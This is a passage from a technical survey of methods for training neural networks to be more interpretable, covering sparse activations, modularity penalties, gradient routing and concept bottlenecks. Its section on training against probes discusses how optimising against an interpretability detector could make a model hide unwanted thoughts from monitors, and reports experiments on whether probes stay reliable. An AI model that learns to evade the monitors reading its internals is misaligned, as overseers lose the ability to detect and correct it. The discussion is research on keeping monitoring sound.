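| Before SoLU | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 2, −2, −2) |
| After SoLU | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (0.98, 0.98, −0.02, −0.02) |
| After layer normalization | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

SoLU shrinks the spread-out feature to a length of about 1.4. Layer normalization then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives both vectors a length of 2 and restores the spread-out feature's original pattern. Researchers inspect the activations before this step, where the feature looks weak, but the next layer receives it at full strength. Pruned circuits can benefit from the same kind of rescaling.

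The algebra makes the problem plainer. Layer normalization ignores the overall size of its input, so dividing every value by Σₖ exp(xₖ) has no effect on the result:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

The division that makes neurons compete thus changes the activations that researchers read without changing what the next layer receives. The exponential still amplifies large values, which somewhat favors the use of single neurons. A feature spread across many neurons reaches the next layer strongly only when no single neuron has a large activation, because a large activation would dominate the normalization.

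To measure the benefit, three of the researchers examined 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, looking at about 20 passages in which it was strongly active, and marked it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, the share was 33% without SoLU and 42% with it, a difference of about five neurons that could be due to chance.

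These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the test ignores weak activations, where SoLU can hide features. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After layer normalization, its weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. The check was informal and not blinded, but its result agrees with the algebra. Elhage and colleagues later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about their measure, especially for comparing architectures.

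The ratings also cover only what activates a neuron, not what effect the neuron has. In a one-layer model, researchers can read this effect from the output weights, which show directly which tokens a neuron promotes. One neuron that responded to text in base64, an encoding that looks like random letters and digits, raised the scores of mixed-case strings and lowered those of common English words. This is good evidence that the neuron has the expected effect. In a deeper model, later layers can change or cancel that effect, so researchers would have to intervene on the neuron to measure it.

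### Capping the number of active neurons

A hard cap on active neurons prevents the problem with layer normalization, because scaling an activation of exactly zero leaves it at zero. Bricken and colleagues trained models with the strictest cap, allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. This ruled out superposition, because two neurons could no longer represent a feature together, but individual neurons were still polysemantic.

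They explain this with a single neuron that is either on or off. The input always contains exactly one of four equally common features, A to D, and each calls for a different next token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts perfectly in a quarter of cases and has to guess among three tokens in the rest. If it responds to A or B, the model always has to choose between two tokens. The average losses are

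¾ · ln 3 ≈ 0.82 for the neuron that responds only to A

ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for the neuron that responds to A or B

The usual language-modelling loss therefore favours the neuron that is harder to interpret. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture could not produce a language model in which each neuron has a single meaning. They instead used *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that split a trained model's activations into a larger set of features.

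Later work on hard caps is more encouraging. *TopK* layers keep the K largest activations and set the rest to zero. *TopK Language Models* (2025) uses them in selected layers of a transformer and reports that many neurons become specialised enough to interpret without a separate autoencoder. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) applied a much tighter cap to a five-layer model trained on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at once.

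A language model described each neuron from the passages that activated it most, then used the description to predict whether the neuron was active in other passages. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per MLP layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, 8 active | 8,192 | 0.866 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Dense, same loss | 1,024 | 0.605 |

The cap accounts for most of the difference, since the dense model of the same width scored only 0.667. However, the sparse model needed eight times as many MLP neurons as a dense model with the same loss.

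This result doesn't refute Bricken and colleagues' argument, because in their example the features outnumber the neurons. Children's stories are simple, so 8,192 neurons per layer may be enough to give most of the useful features their own neuron. A score of 0.866 is also compatible with some neurons being mixed, and the test again gives more weight to strong activations than to weak ones. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP to imitate a sparse one, each dense neuron combined about 150 of the sparse neurons. This is fairly direct evidence that a dense layer can store many features in superposition.

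They also tested whether the model uses its readable neurons. The model assigns "eat" a probability of 0.98 after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". It kept 95% of that probability when all but 11 MLP neurons were set to zero, and 20% when just those 11 were removed. One of the 11 seemed to represent hunger. Forcing it to a strongly negative value made "eat", "eating" and "ate" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely.

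This change is in the direction that the neuron's supposed role predicts, which is evidence of causal use. However, the neuron can never be negative in normal operation, so a better test would replace its activation with the value from a sentence about a character who isn't hungry. On 14 of 15 further prompts, a set of at most 50 neurons also reproduced at least 95% of the original probability, and the median set had 12 neurons. Korznikov and colleagues searched for each set separately and zeroed everything else, so Drori's concerns about misleading circuits apply here too.

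### Networks with fewer class-selective neurons

All of these methods assume that neurons with clear meanings are worth having. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether image classifiers need one common kind of readable neuron, which responds mainly to a single class. For each unit, they compared its average activation on its preferred class, μ_max, with its average on all other classes, μ_rest:

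SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A unit whose activation averages 3 on pictures of cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity index of 0.5. The index runs from 0, for a unit that responds equally to every class, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by a constant doesn't change the index, so a network can't reduce a penalty on it just by rescaling.

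They trained networks on the loss

L = L_task − α · (average SI)

where the average covers every convolutional layer. A positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α penalises it. The table shows what happened to ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on a dataset called Tiny ImageNet.

| α | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| −3 | 0.12 | no significant difference from α = 0 |
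| +5 | higher than at α = 0 | about 25% |

Reducing selectivity by more than a third improved accuracy by two percentage points, and removing about two-thirds of it did not hurt accuracy. Even the smallest increase in selectivity tested lowered accuracy. A smaller network trained on CIFAR10, an easier dataset, kept its accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5 and lost only about two points when selectivity fell by a factor of 20. Each setting was trained 20 times, so these results are unlikely to be due to chance.

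The networks might have preserved their selectivity in combinations of units, which the penalty does not measure. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective linear combinations and found that these also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where their selectivity hardly changed. Some class information may therefore have moved into combinations of units in those two layers, but the penalty had also changed the representation in earlier layers.

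An ordinary classifier therefore has many class-selective neurons that it didn't need to develop. A neuron that responds to cats is easy to find and explain, but its existence doesn't show that recognising cats requires such a neuron. These experiments also don't show that the selective neurons in an ordinary network are unused. As with syntactic attention, a trained network may depend on them even though it could have learned to work without them.

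A neuron can also have low class selectivity and still be easy to interpret. For example, a neuron that responds to fur may be active for dozens of animal classes. The results are therefore evidence against forcing each neuron to prefer one class, but they provide little evidence about forcing each to represent one simple feature. The drop in accuracy at positive α at least shows that the reward changed the network's computation. The reward applied to every convolutional layer, so the network had fewer ways to bypass it than with the attention penalties that covered a single layer.

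### Losses written on a probe

A *probe* is a small classifier that detects a concept from a network's activations. To build one, researchers run labelled texts through the network and record the activation vector h at some layer. They fit weights w and a constant b so that w · h + b is positive when the concept is present. A probe can combine many neurons, so it can detect a concept even if no single neuron represents it.

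An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but Madsen and colleagues note that the model may not use it at all, as with the idle unit in the earlier two-path example. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, therefore recommends combining probes with causal tests.

Some designers use a probe's score in training, usually to make an unwanted behaviour less common. One option is a structural penalty:

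L = L_task + λp(h)

Here p(h) is the probability that the probe assigns to the unwanted concept, such as toxicity. Training then changes the activations directly to lower the score. The probe can also be used only to judge the model's outputs. Preference training, for instance, can use the probe's scores to choose a better and a worse response from several, then train the model to make the better one more likely. Supervised concept units, covered in a later section, instead put the readout on the path to the output.

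### The dispute over training on internals

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) stated the best-known objection to such training in a 2022 essay. MIRI's revised version, *AGI Ruin*, includes the line "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." The reasoning is that a detector's score can fall because the model has fewer harmful thoughts or because the detector has become worse at recognising them, and training rewards both. A developer could therefore end up with a model that still has harmful thoughts and a detector that no longer finds them.

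Many safety researchers conclude that developers should use interpretability only to audit the finished model, not to train it, so that the model doesn't learn to pass the audit. In 2026, Neel Nanda and Steven Byrnes each defended research on using a model's internals in training, under different conditions.

Nanda, an interpretability researcher, argues that all training optimises an imperfect stand-in for what developers want. He considers it an empirical question whether internals are a worse stand-in than outputs. He expects the approach to work best when the model has an easy, desirable way to satisfy the loss, because gradient descent tends to find the easiest solution. If the model can only do well on the task by defeating the probe, the probe has to be very robust.

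His conditions concern the probe and its purpose. A probe that stays fixed during training worries him less, since researchers can probably fit a new one afterwards. He expects repeatedly refitting the probe during training to be more effective, but this worries him more because it pressures the model to make the concept unreadable by any similar probe. He also thinks using probes to improve coding style, for example, would damage safety audits less than using them to train away deception. He supports research on these questions without assuming that developers should use the methods in their most advanced models.

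Critics reply that this misplaces the burden of proof. If a method appears to remove bad behaviour, a company may adopt it before anyone has an independent detector to check the result. This is a strong objection to deploying the method, but a weaker one to small experiments that measure the damage.

Byrnes accepts that Yudkowsky's argument applies to the usual way of training language models. His defence applies to a different design, modelled on the human brain. People feel compassion when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so he infers that the brain's reward system responds to the content of beliefs. He thinks this works because separate processes update beliefs and desires. Failed predictions change beliefs, while rewards change desires, so a reward based on reading beliefs puts no direct pressure on the beliefs to become unreadable.

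The idea requires that the reward not train the part of the system that the detector reads. Language models don't meet this condition, since the same weights store their knowledge and determine their behaviour. Byrnes acknowledges that indirect pressure remains even in the brain-like design, because rewards can reinforce behaviour that the detector happens to miss. He considers the idea worth studying but does not present it as a solution.

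### Probes after training

Experiments on language models have begun to test some of these claims. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained a one-billion-parameter model to respond less toxically to hostile comments. The model wrote five responses to each comment, and either a probe or a separate classifier that read only the text picked the least and most toxic ones for preference training.

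Wehner and Fritz used the AUC to measure how well probes could still detect toxicity after training. The AUC is the chance that a probe scores a toxic response higher than a non-toxic one. They tested probes kept out of training and new probes fitted to the trained model. Before training, 23% of responses were toxic.

| Judge of the responses | Toxic responses after training | AUC, probes kept out of training | AUC, new probes |
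|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Preference training with probes reduced toxicity and kept the concept readable from the model's internals. Toxicity became harder to read when the judge saw only the text, so leaving internals out of training doesn't guarantee that they stay readable. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing between responses by their probe scores encourages the model to preserve what the probe reads, but they did not test this explanation.

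Wehner and Fritz also tried the direct penalty while training the model on toxic comments. The share of toxic responses rose from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it. The probes used in the penalty became slightly less accurate, with AUCs of 0.942 to 0.958, compared with 0.974 after ordinary training. New probes reached 0.957 to 0.973, which is about as good as after ordinary training. Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment only once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the penalty's benefit is a difference of three responses. The results are weak evidence that the penalty helps, and somewhat better evidence that a new probe can still find the concept.

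*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) is directly relevant to Nanda's concern about refitting. Training against a fixed probe did little to reduce the unwanted behaviour. Updating the probe throughout training made models less likely to help with harmful requests and, in a separate experiment, more honest. After this training, new probes detected harmfulness and dishonesty about as well as probes had before it.

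This supports Nanda's expectation that refitting makes the method more effective, but not his fear that it makes the concept unreadable. But the training was fairly light and included an extra loss that kept the model close to its original behaviour, so longer or stronger training could have a different effect. Probes for the trained concepts also can't show whether other interpretability tools still work. The models' behaviour changed in a way that a designer might not quite expect, as they rarely refused harmful requests and often interpreted them as harmless ones.

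The largest reported benefit comes from Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools. Its 2026 report, *Features as Rewards*, describes using probes to reduce *hallucinations* (false factual claims) in a 12-billion-parameter model. Some probes detect claims that are likely to be false, and others rate the model's attempts to correct or withdraw them. The probes' scores served as rewards in reinforcement learning. The probes ran on a frozen copy of the original model, so training could not change the activations that determined the reward.

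The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations on 999 test prompts, but most of this reduction did not come from a change in the model's own habits:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims by itself | 10 |
| Earlier corrections in a response prevent later errors | 35 |
| Corrections and withdrawals fix individual claims | 12.5 |

The last two depend on running the probes while the model writes. Even without the training, the original model showed a context effect of 24.9 points when prompted to insert corrections. The headline figure therefore reflects the model and its monitoring system together, and the effect of training alone is much smaller.

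Goodfire also found that the probes, which it had fitted to the original model, worked equally well on the trained model's activations. This is encouraging for monitoring, but because the experiment used a frozen copy, it tested an indirect reward. Yudkowsky's argument applies less strongly to such a reward than to a penalty on the activations themselves.

Goodfire's starting point was that the original model's activations contained information about its errors that it did not seem to use properly when writing. Researchers could test whether training changed this by altering the activations along the direction a probe reads while the model is making a factual claim. If raising the signal for a false claim made the trained model more cautious but not the original model, training would have connected the information to the output.

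## Training networks to form separate modules

A designer can try to divide a network into groups of neurons with separate jobs, instead of making each neuron readable. An auditor could then study one group at a time, and an engineer could delete the group that holds an unwanted ability. This goal combines two properties, which *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* measures separately. A network has *structural modularity* if the connections inside each group are strong and those between groups weak or absent. It has *functional modularity* if each group does a distinct job, so that removing the group impairs that job and little else.

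Wiring two groups of neurons separately doesn't guarantee that they will compute different things. Suppose a network has to output c + d and does so by adding the outputs of two groups that share no connections. One group could compute c and the other d. But both groups could instead compute (c + d)/2, in which case removing either one would halve every output.

*Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (Korte, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) compared a recurrent network of 50 units with one made of two isolated modules of 25 units, each receiving the inputs for one task. When the initial weights were large, the two networks performed about equally well and organised their internal representations in similar ways. The separation made a clear difference only when the initial weights were small, in which case the modular network used overlapping patterns of activity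 for similar tasks and separate patterns for dissimilar ones.

### Measuring how well a network divides

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treat a network as a graph. Each neuron is a node, and the edge between two neurons in adjacent layers has the absolute value of the weight that connects them. For a division into groups X₁ to X_k, the *normalized cut*, or n-cut, is

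n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ)

W(Xᵢ) is the total weight of the edges that leave group i. The volume, vol(Xᵢ), is the sum of the edge weights at each neuron in the group, so it counts every edge inside the group twice. A lower n-cut means the groups are more separate.

For example, inputs A and B might each connect to both neurons C and D, with A and C in one group and B and D in the other.

| Weights inside groups (A–C, B–D) | Weights between groups (A–D, B–C) | W for each group | vol for each group | n-cut |
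|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 1 |

The n-cut divided by the number of groups is roughly the share of connection weight that crosses between groups. In the middle row, this share is about 0.4/2, or a fifth.

A real network has too many possible divisions to check each one, so Filan and colleagues used an approximate method called spectral clustering to find a good division into 12 groups. They also compared each network with 50 copies whose weights they had randomly shuffled within each layer, because a network with a few large weights and many tiny ones is easy to divide however the weights are arranged.

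Before training, networks for recognising handwritten digits had n-cuts of 10.2 to 10.4, meaning that about 85% of the connection weight crossed between groups. After ordinary training and the removal of 90% of the weights, their average n-cut was 8.88, compared with 9.18 for the shuffled copies. Each of the five networks was more clusterable than all of its copies. Ordinary training therefore produces some structural modularity, although most of the weight still crosses between groups.

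It is less clear that this structure reflects a division of labour. Dropout lowered the n-cut to 8.35, although it only disables units at random and doesn't assign them different functions. Lange et al., in *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, also found that dropout greatly increased modularity. In their results, groups based on what units respond to had little in common with groups based on what units affect, so which units share a function depends on how function is defined.

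Filan and colleagues tested whether clusterability was linked to function by changing the task. In one task, networks had to give the last digit of the sum of two digits shown side by side. These networks could process the two halves of the image separately, and they were more clusterable, relative to their shuffled copies, than networks that saw two digits of the same class. But networks trained on a mixture of handwritten digits and images of vertical lines had n-cuts between those of networks trained on either dataset alone. If they had given each kind of image its own module, their n-cuts should have been lower than both.

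### Penalties on connections between groups

To train for clusterability, Filan and colleagues needed a penalty that changes smoothly with the weights. They used eigenvalues of the graph's normalized Laplacian, I − D⁻¹A, where A contains the edge weights and D the total edge weight at each neuron. The second-smallest eigenvalue is low when the graph divides easily into two groups, and the next eigenvalues are low when it divides easily into more groups. In the example with four neurons, the second-smallest eigenvalue is 0, 0.4 and 1 in the three rows, equal to the n-cut in each.

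A network could lower this penalty without becoming more modular. If its neurons replace negative inputs with zero and leave positive ones unchanged, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the network's output. Suppose a neuron has an incoming weight of 1 from its own group and an outgoing weight of 1 to another group. Changing these to 10 and 0.1 makes the groups look much more separate. Filan and colleagues prevented this by rescaling every hidden neuron's incoming weights to a fixed total size after each training step.

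They tested the penalty on small networks that classified digits from images of 7 × 7 pixels. The table gives averages over ten networks.

| Training | n-cut | n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks that beat all 50 copies | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Ordinary, then pruned | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
| With penalty | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
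| With penalty, then pruned | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

Filan and colleagues conclude that the penalty makes networks more clusterable with little loss of accuracy, but no single result fully supports both claims. Without pruning, accuracy changed little and the n-cut, which is lower for more clusterable networks, fell. But shuffling the weights lowered the n-cut further. The penalty had produced a mix of large and small weights that made the network easy to divide, but it had not arranged those weights into especially separate groups. With pruning, the arrangement improved, but the error rate rose from 6.6% to 10.4%.

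A simpler method worked better in larger networks of this type. Before training, Filan and colleagues gave each hidden neuron one of ten random tags, multiplied weights between differently tagged neurons by 0.6, and multiplied weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. After training and pruning, the n-cut was 5.75 instead of 8.88, with no loss of accuracy. The method had much less effect in convolutional networks. The tags had nothing to do with the task, so a low n-cut reveals little about function.

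*Brain-inspired modular training* penalises long connections instead of connections between chosen groups. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, point out that exchanging two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes neither the loss nor the most popular penalties. Ordinary training therefore gives related neurons no reason to be near one another. Their method assigns every neuron a position in space and adds a cost proportional to the length of each connection:

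R = Σ |wᵢⱼ| dᵢⱼ

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between neurons i and j. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes the full method as a combination of this cost, an ordinary penalty on the absolute weights, and a step that swaps neurons. A weight of 0.5 costs 2 at a distance of 4 but only 0.5 at a distance of 1, so swapping can bring strongly connected neurons together when gradient descent would not.

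On many simple tasks, the resulting networks had modules visible in a diagram. In networks trained on mathematical formulas, the layout showed how each formula was built from simpler parts. Researchers can check these diagrams against the known decomposition of each formula. A tidy diagram is weaker evidence on a task without a known decomposition. Swapping neurons changes only where they are drawn, so part of the tidiness comes from the layout rather than the computation. Researchers would still have to remove each visible module to find out what it does.

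### What happens when researchers remove a module

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, did run such removals, after training networks with a more direct penalty. They divided the neurons on each side of a weight matrix into four groups of equal size and calculated the share of the squared weights that stays within matching groups:

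C = Σ_inside w² / Σ_all w²

L = L_task − λC

In the example with weights of 4 and 1, C = 32/34, or 0.94, even though a fifth of the absolute weight crosses between the groups. A network with a high C can therefore still have many small connections between groups. Golechha and colleagues grouped neighbouring neurons because choosing the groups with a clustering algorithm gave only slightly better starting points, and the advantage disappeared during training.

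Separate wiring was easy to obtain. In an ordinary image classifier, even a good division into two groups had C = 0.6, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. A one-layer transformer trained with the penalty learned to solve modular addition perfectly, and every component became fully clustered. Its embeddings had almost the same mathematical pattern as those of an ordinary transformer trained on the same task, which suggests that it learned the same algorithm despite its different wiring.

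Golechha and colleagues tested what each group does by setting either its activations or those of all the other groups to zero. In a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, one group was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, and another was sufficient for recognising ships. Groups in a classifier trained without the penalty also specialised in particular classes, so this apparent functional modularity may not be due to the penalty.

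The results for language models were different but led to the same conclusion. In GPT-2 and Pythia, a single group usually could not make the right prediction by itself, with or without the penalty. In Gemma, fine-tuned on chemistry problems, the groups hardly specialised either with or without the penalty, and the model trained without it performed better. Golechha and colleagues conclude that their penalty did not increase specialisation on the tasks they tested, though it might have done so at a finer level than they examined.

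In GPT-2 and Pythia, the penalty applied only to the matrices that lead into and out of the MLP layers, so attention and the residual stream could still combine the outputs of all four groups before the next layer. A group that is isolated within one matrix is therefore not a separate module of the whole model.

Golechha and colleagues do report one benefit of smaller circuits. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's circuits had 61% more parameters on average than the clustered network's. But splitting a matrix into four completely separate groups removes three-quarters of its weights, so a circuit can be smaller without being simpler, as with sparse weights. An earlier paper, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (2024), presented modular training more optimistically, and Golechha withdrew its updated version in July 2025.

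### Modules in ordinary language models

The comparison with an unpenalised network is essential because large language models develop functional modules without the penalty. Han and colleagues tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain. The neurons most important for two tasks overlapped by 12.9% on average if the tasks were in the same domain and by 3.0% if they were not. An algorithm that grouped the tasks by overlap largely recovered the four domains.

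As noted earlier, ablating one task's most important neurons mainly harmed other tasks in the same domain. The size of the effect varied between domains:

| Domain of the neurons | Drop in accuracy, other tasks in the domain | Drop in accuracy, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

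Disabling language neurons caused grammatical errors but mostly left the reasoning intact. Disabling neurons for physical reasoning led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. A designer who imposes modules would want selective effects like these.

Shared vocabulary could explain part of the grouping, since social tasks contain words for people and physical tasks contain words for objects. So Han and colleagues also tested GPT-2, which can represent the meanings of such words but can't solve the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other. The finer division therefore seems to depend on the model being able to do the tasks.

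The neurons for different domains were mostly in the same middle and late layers, so these modules are not separate blocks of the network. Han and colleagues did not measure how strongly the groups were connected, so it remains open whether the functional modules are also structural ones. They suggest that specialisation arises because it keeps computations from interfering with one another, both when the model processes text and when training updates its weights.

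To show that a penalty creates functional modules, researchers need to find more selective effects than in an ordinary network trained on the same data. Golechha and colleagues made this comparison and found no increase in selectivity. A method that does not increase overall specialisation could still be useful if it let a designer decide in advance what each module holds and where to find it.

### Choosing where a network learns

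Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by controlling which parts of a network learn from which examples. In ordinary training, every example produces a gradient that can update every weight. Gradient routing multiplies parts of the gradient by a mask that depends on the example. If h is an activation and m its mask, the network uses

m·h + (1 − m)·stop(h)

where stop(h) has the same value as h but blocks the gradient. The sum is always h, so the mask doesn't change the output. With m = 1, the example updates the weights that produce h as usual. With m = 0, it cannot update them through h.

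In the simplest experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct them. They routed digits 0–4 to one half of these numbers and 5–9 to the other, and added a penalty on large activations. They then trained a new decoder on only the half meant for 5–9. This decoder reconstructed 5–9 but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. This is strong evidence of separation, because the new decoder could have learned to reconstruct 0–4 if that half had contained much information about them.

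Routing also affected examples that the researchers had not labelled. They trained a language model with 303 million parameters and routed the word "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream. The output directions for "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also came to align with that dimension, and increasing its value made the model write about California. Cloud and colleagues call this spread to related material *absorption*.

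A small example shows how absorption can work. Suppose a word's score is a + b, where a comes from the chosen region and b from the rest of the network. Both start at 0, and the correct score is 1. Labelled examples update only a, while unlabelled ones update both equally. If half the examples are labelled, b grows half as fast as a, so training ends with a = 2/3 and b = 1/3. Deleting the region then removes two-thirds of the ability, although only half the examples were labelled. If the region were switched off on unlabelled examples, b would have to reach 1 by itself, and deleting the region would remove nothing.

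Cloud and colleagues used this effect to make a model forget a topic. Their method has three steps:

1. Add extra neurons to some layers.
2. Train the model from scratch. On chosen words in texts about the topic, reduce the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, or even make it negative.
3. Delete the extra neurons, then briefly train on other texts to repair the damage.

The researchers first tried routing on children's stories about forests and trees. When only some of these stories had labels, routing removed more of the model's ability with them than leaving the labelled stories out of training did. When all of them had labels, leaving them out was the method most robust to retraining on 64 forest stories. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of routed data. A rival method that used a separate module only for labelled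 forest stories failed unless every forest story had a label, as expected from the small example.

In a larger test, Cloud and colleagues used a language model with 700 million parameters. They routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. After deleting these neurons, they trained the model on ordinary text for 32 steps, then tried to restore its virology knowledge by retraining it on two biology texts.

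| Text | Original loss | Loss after deletion | Loss after repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology texts used to test unlearning | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| The same texts without the routed words | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 |
| Ordinary educational web pages | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

Deleting the neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on the biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary pages, so it did not selectively remove biology. Either the region had also learned things that ordinary text requires, or the rest of the model had come to depend on its output. The effect became selective only after the repair, when the loss was still 0.182 higher on the biology texts and 0.032 higher on ordinary pages (increases in perplexity of about 20% and 3%).

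The remaining gap suggests that the region held more of the model's knowledge of biology than of its other knowledge. The result was similar without the routed words, which shows that the model had lost more than those 20 words. But a model whose perplexity is only 20% higher still predicts biology text fairly well, so the deletion weakened this knowledge without eliminating it. Deleting the same number of neurons from an ordinarily trained model, then repairing it in the same way, would show how much of the gap comes from routing.

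Routing gave cleaner control in a small game, where an agent moved around a grid containing a diamond and a ghost. The researchers wanted the agent to reach diamonds, but the training signal showed which of the two it had reached only in some episodes. They routed those episodes to a diamond module or a ghost module, depending on what the agent had reached. Using only the diamond module then steered the agent towards diamonds, even in places where the training signal would not have distinguished them from ghosts. An agent trained with ordinary rewards learned to avoid ghosts where the signal distinguished them from diamonds and to seek nearby ghosts where it did not. The game is very simple, and the method requires the agent to behave sensibly after losing a module. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that agents do not always do so.

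### A loss at every layer

Gradient routing requires labels for what each region should hold. Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, instead tries to make specialised heads easier to find and control without specifying what each head should do. Kerce reasons that ordinary training lets several layers do the same work, so later components can make up for a missing head (self-repair). Training every layer to predict the next token itself might force each one to make a distinct contribution.

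Kerce trained a transformer with six layers of six heads on grade-school texts. The output matrix converts the residual stream into a prediction after every layer, and the loss is

L = L_final + 0.1 Σ_ℓ ((ℓ + 1)/6) L_ℓ

where ℓ runs from 0 to 4 for the first five layers. The model also has learned gates that can turn down each head's output, and it keeps the original token embeddings separate from the information that later layers add. A control model has the same gates and the same separation, but its loss applies only to the final prediction. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of the per-layer loss.

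This loss made more predictions settle early. In the model with per-layer supervision, 26% of predictions settled in the first two layers, compared with 5% in the control. Kerce then set the output of selected heads in the last layer to zero and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer.

| Task | Test cases | Change with per-layer loss | Change in control | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
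| Keep a word's capitalization | 8 | −11.4 points | −2.1 points | 5.4 |
| Match a pronoun's gender | 16 | −2.0 points | −0.3 points | 6.7 |
| Resolve a pronoun using world knowledge | 50 | +1.15 points | +0.05 points | 23 |

Kerce summarises these results as effects 5 to 23 times larger. The 23-fold ratio is the least informative because it compares two small effects in which removing the heads helped. The 95% confidence interval for the larger effect runs from −0.38 to 3.12 points, so its direction is uncertain. Dividing by a number close to zero also produces a very large ratio.

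The capitalization result is more relevant, but it comes from only eight cases. A heat map in the same paper gives different figures for what appears to be the same test, with a drop of 2.7 points in the supervised model and 0.7 in the control. In the same heat map, removing these heads lowered the pronoun gender score by 3.3 points in the control and 0.2 in the supervised model, so the control's heads did affect its behaviour, but on a different task.

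This suggests another explanation for the small effect on capitalization. Kerce removed the same numbered heads from both models, but two separately trained models may use different heads for the same job, so the control might depend just as much on a few other heads. Self-repair is also limited because only one MLP and the final normalization follow the heads in the last layer. To show that backups were masking the heads' importance in the control, Kerce would also have to measure the heads' direct effects.

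Two other results are more convincing. On the 50 pronoun cases, the effect of removing the heads varied ten times as much from case to case in the supervised model as in the control, with standard deviations of 6.32 and 0.63 points. The supervised model's predictions therefore depended more on these heads, whether the heads helped or hurt. Scaling the heads' attention from 0 to 1.5 times its normal strength also changed capitalization smoothly, over a range about four times as wide as in the control. A fairer comparison would search each model for its own most important heads and test them on a larger set of new examples.

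## Concept bottlenecks and the information that gets around them

A module can do a separate job that no person has a name for. A *concept bottleneck model* instead gives every unit in one layer a named meaning and sends the whole prediction through that layer. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one that grades arthritis from X-rays of the knee. One network, g, turns the image x into scores ĉ for ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space. A second network, f, turns those scores into a grade:

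ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

Concept bottlenecks are attractive because correcting a concept should correct the answer. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, they can change that score, and f recomputes the grade. A loss on a probe doesn't guarantee this, because the rest of the network need not use what the probe reads. Koh and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers to predict the concepts as a second output. These were the most accurate models on one of the two tasks, but changing their concept predictions does not affect their answers.

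There are three ways to train the two networks:

- *Independent*: g learns to predict the true concepts from images, and f learns to predict the label from the true concepts. The two meet only after training.
- *Sequential*: g learns first, and f then learns from the scores that g produces.
- *Joint*: both learn together on the loss L_label + λL_concepts, so errors in the label can also change the concept scores.

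The table shows test errors for the arthritis grades, which run from 0 to 3, and for a task with 200 bird species and 112 concepts such as wing colour.

| Training | Arthritis grade (root mean square error) | Bird species (share wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
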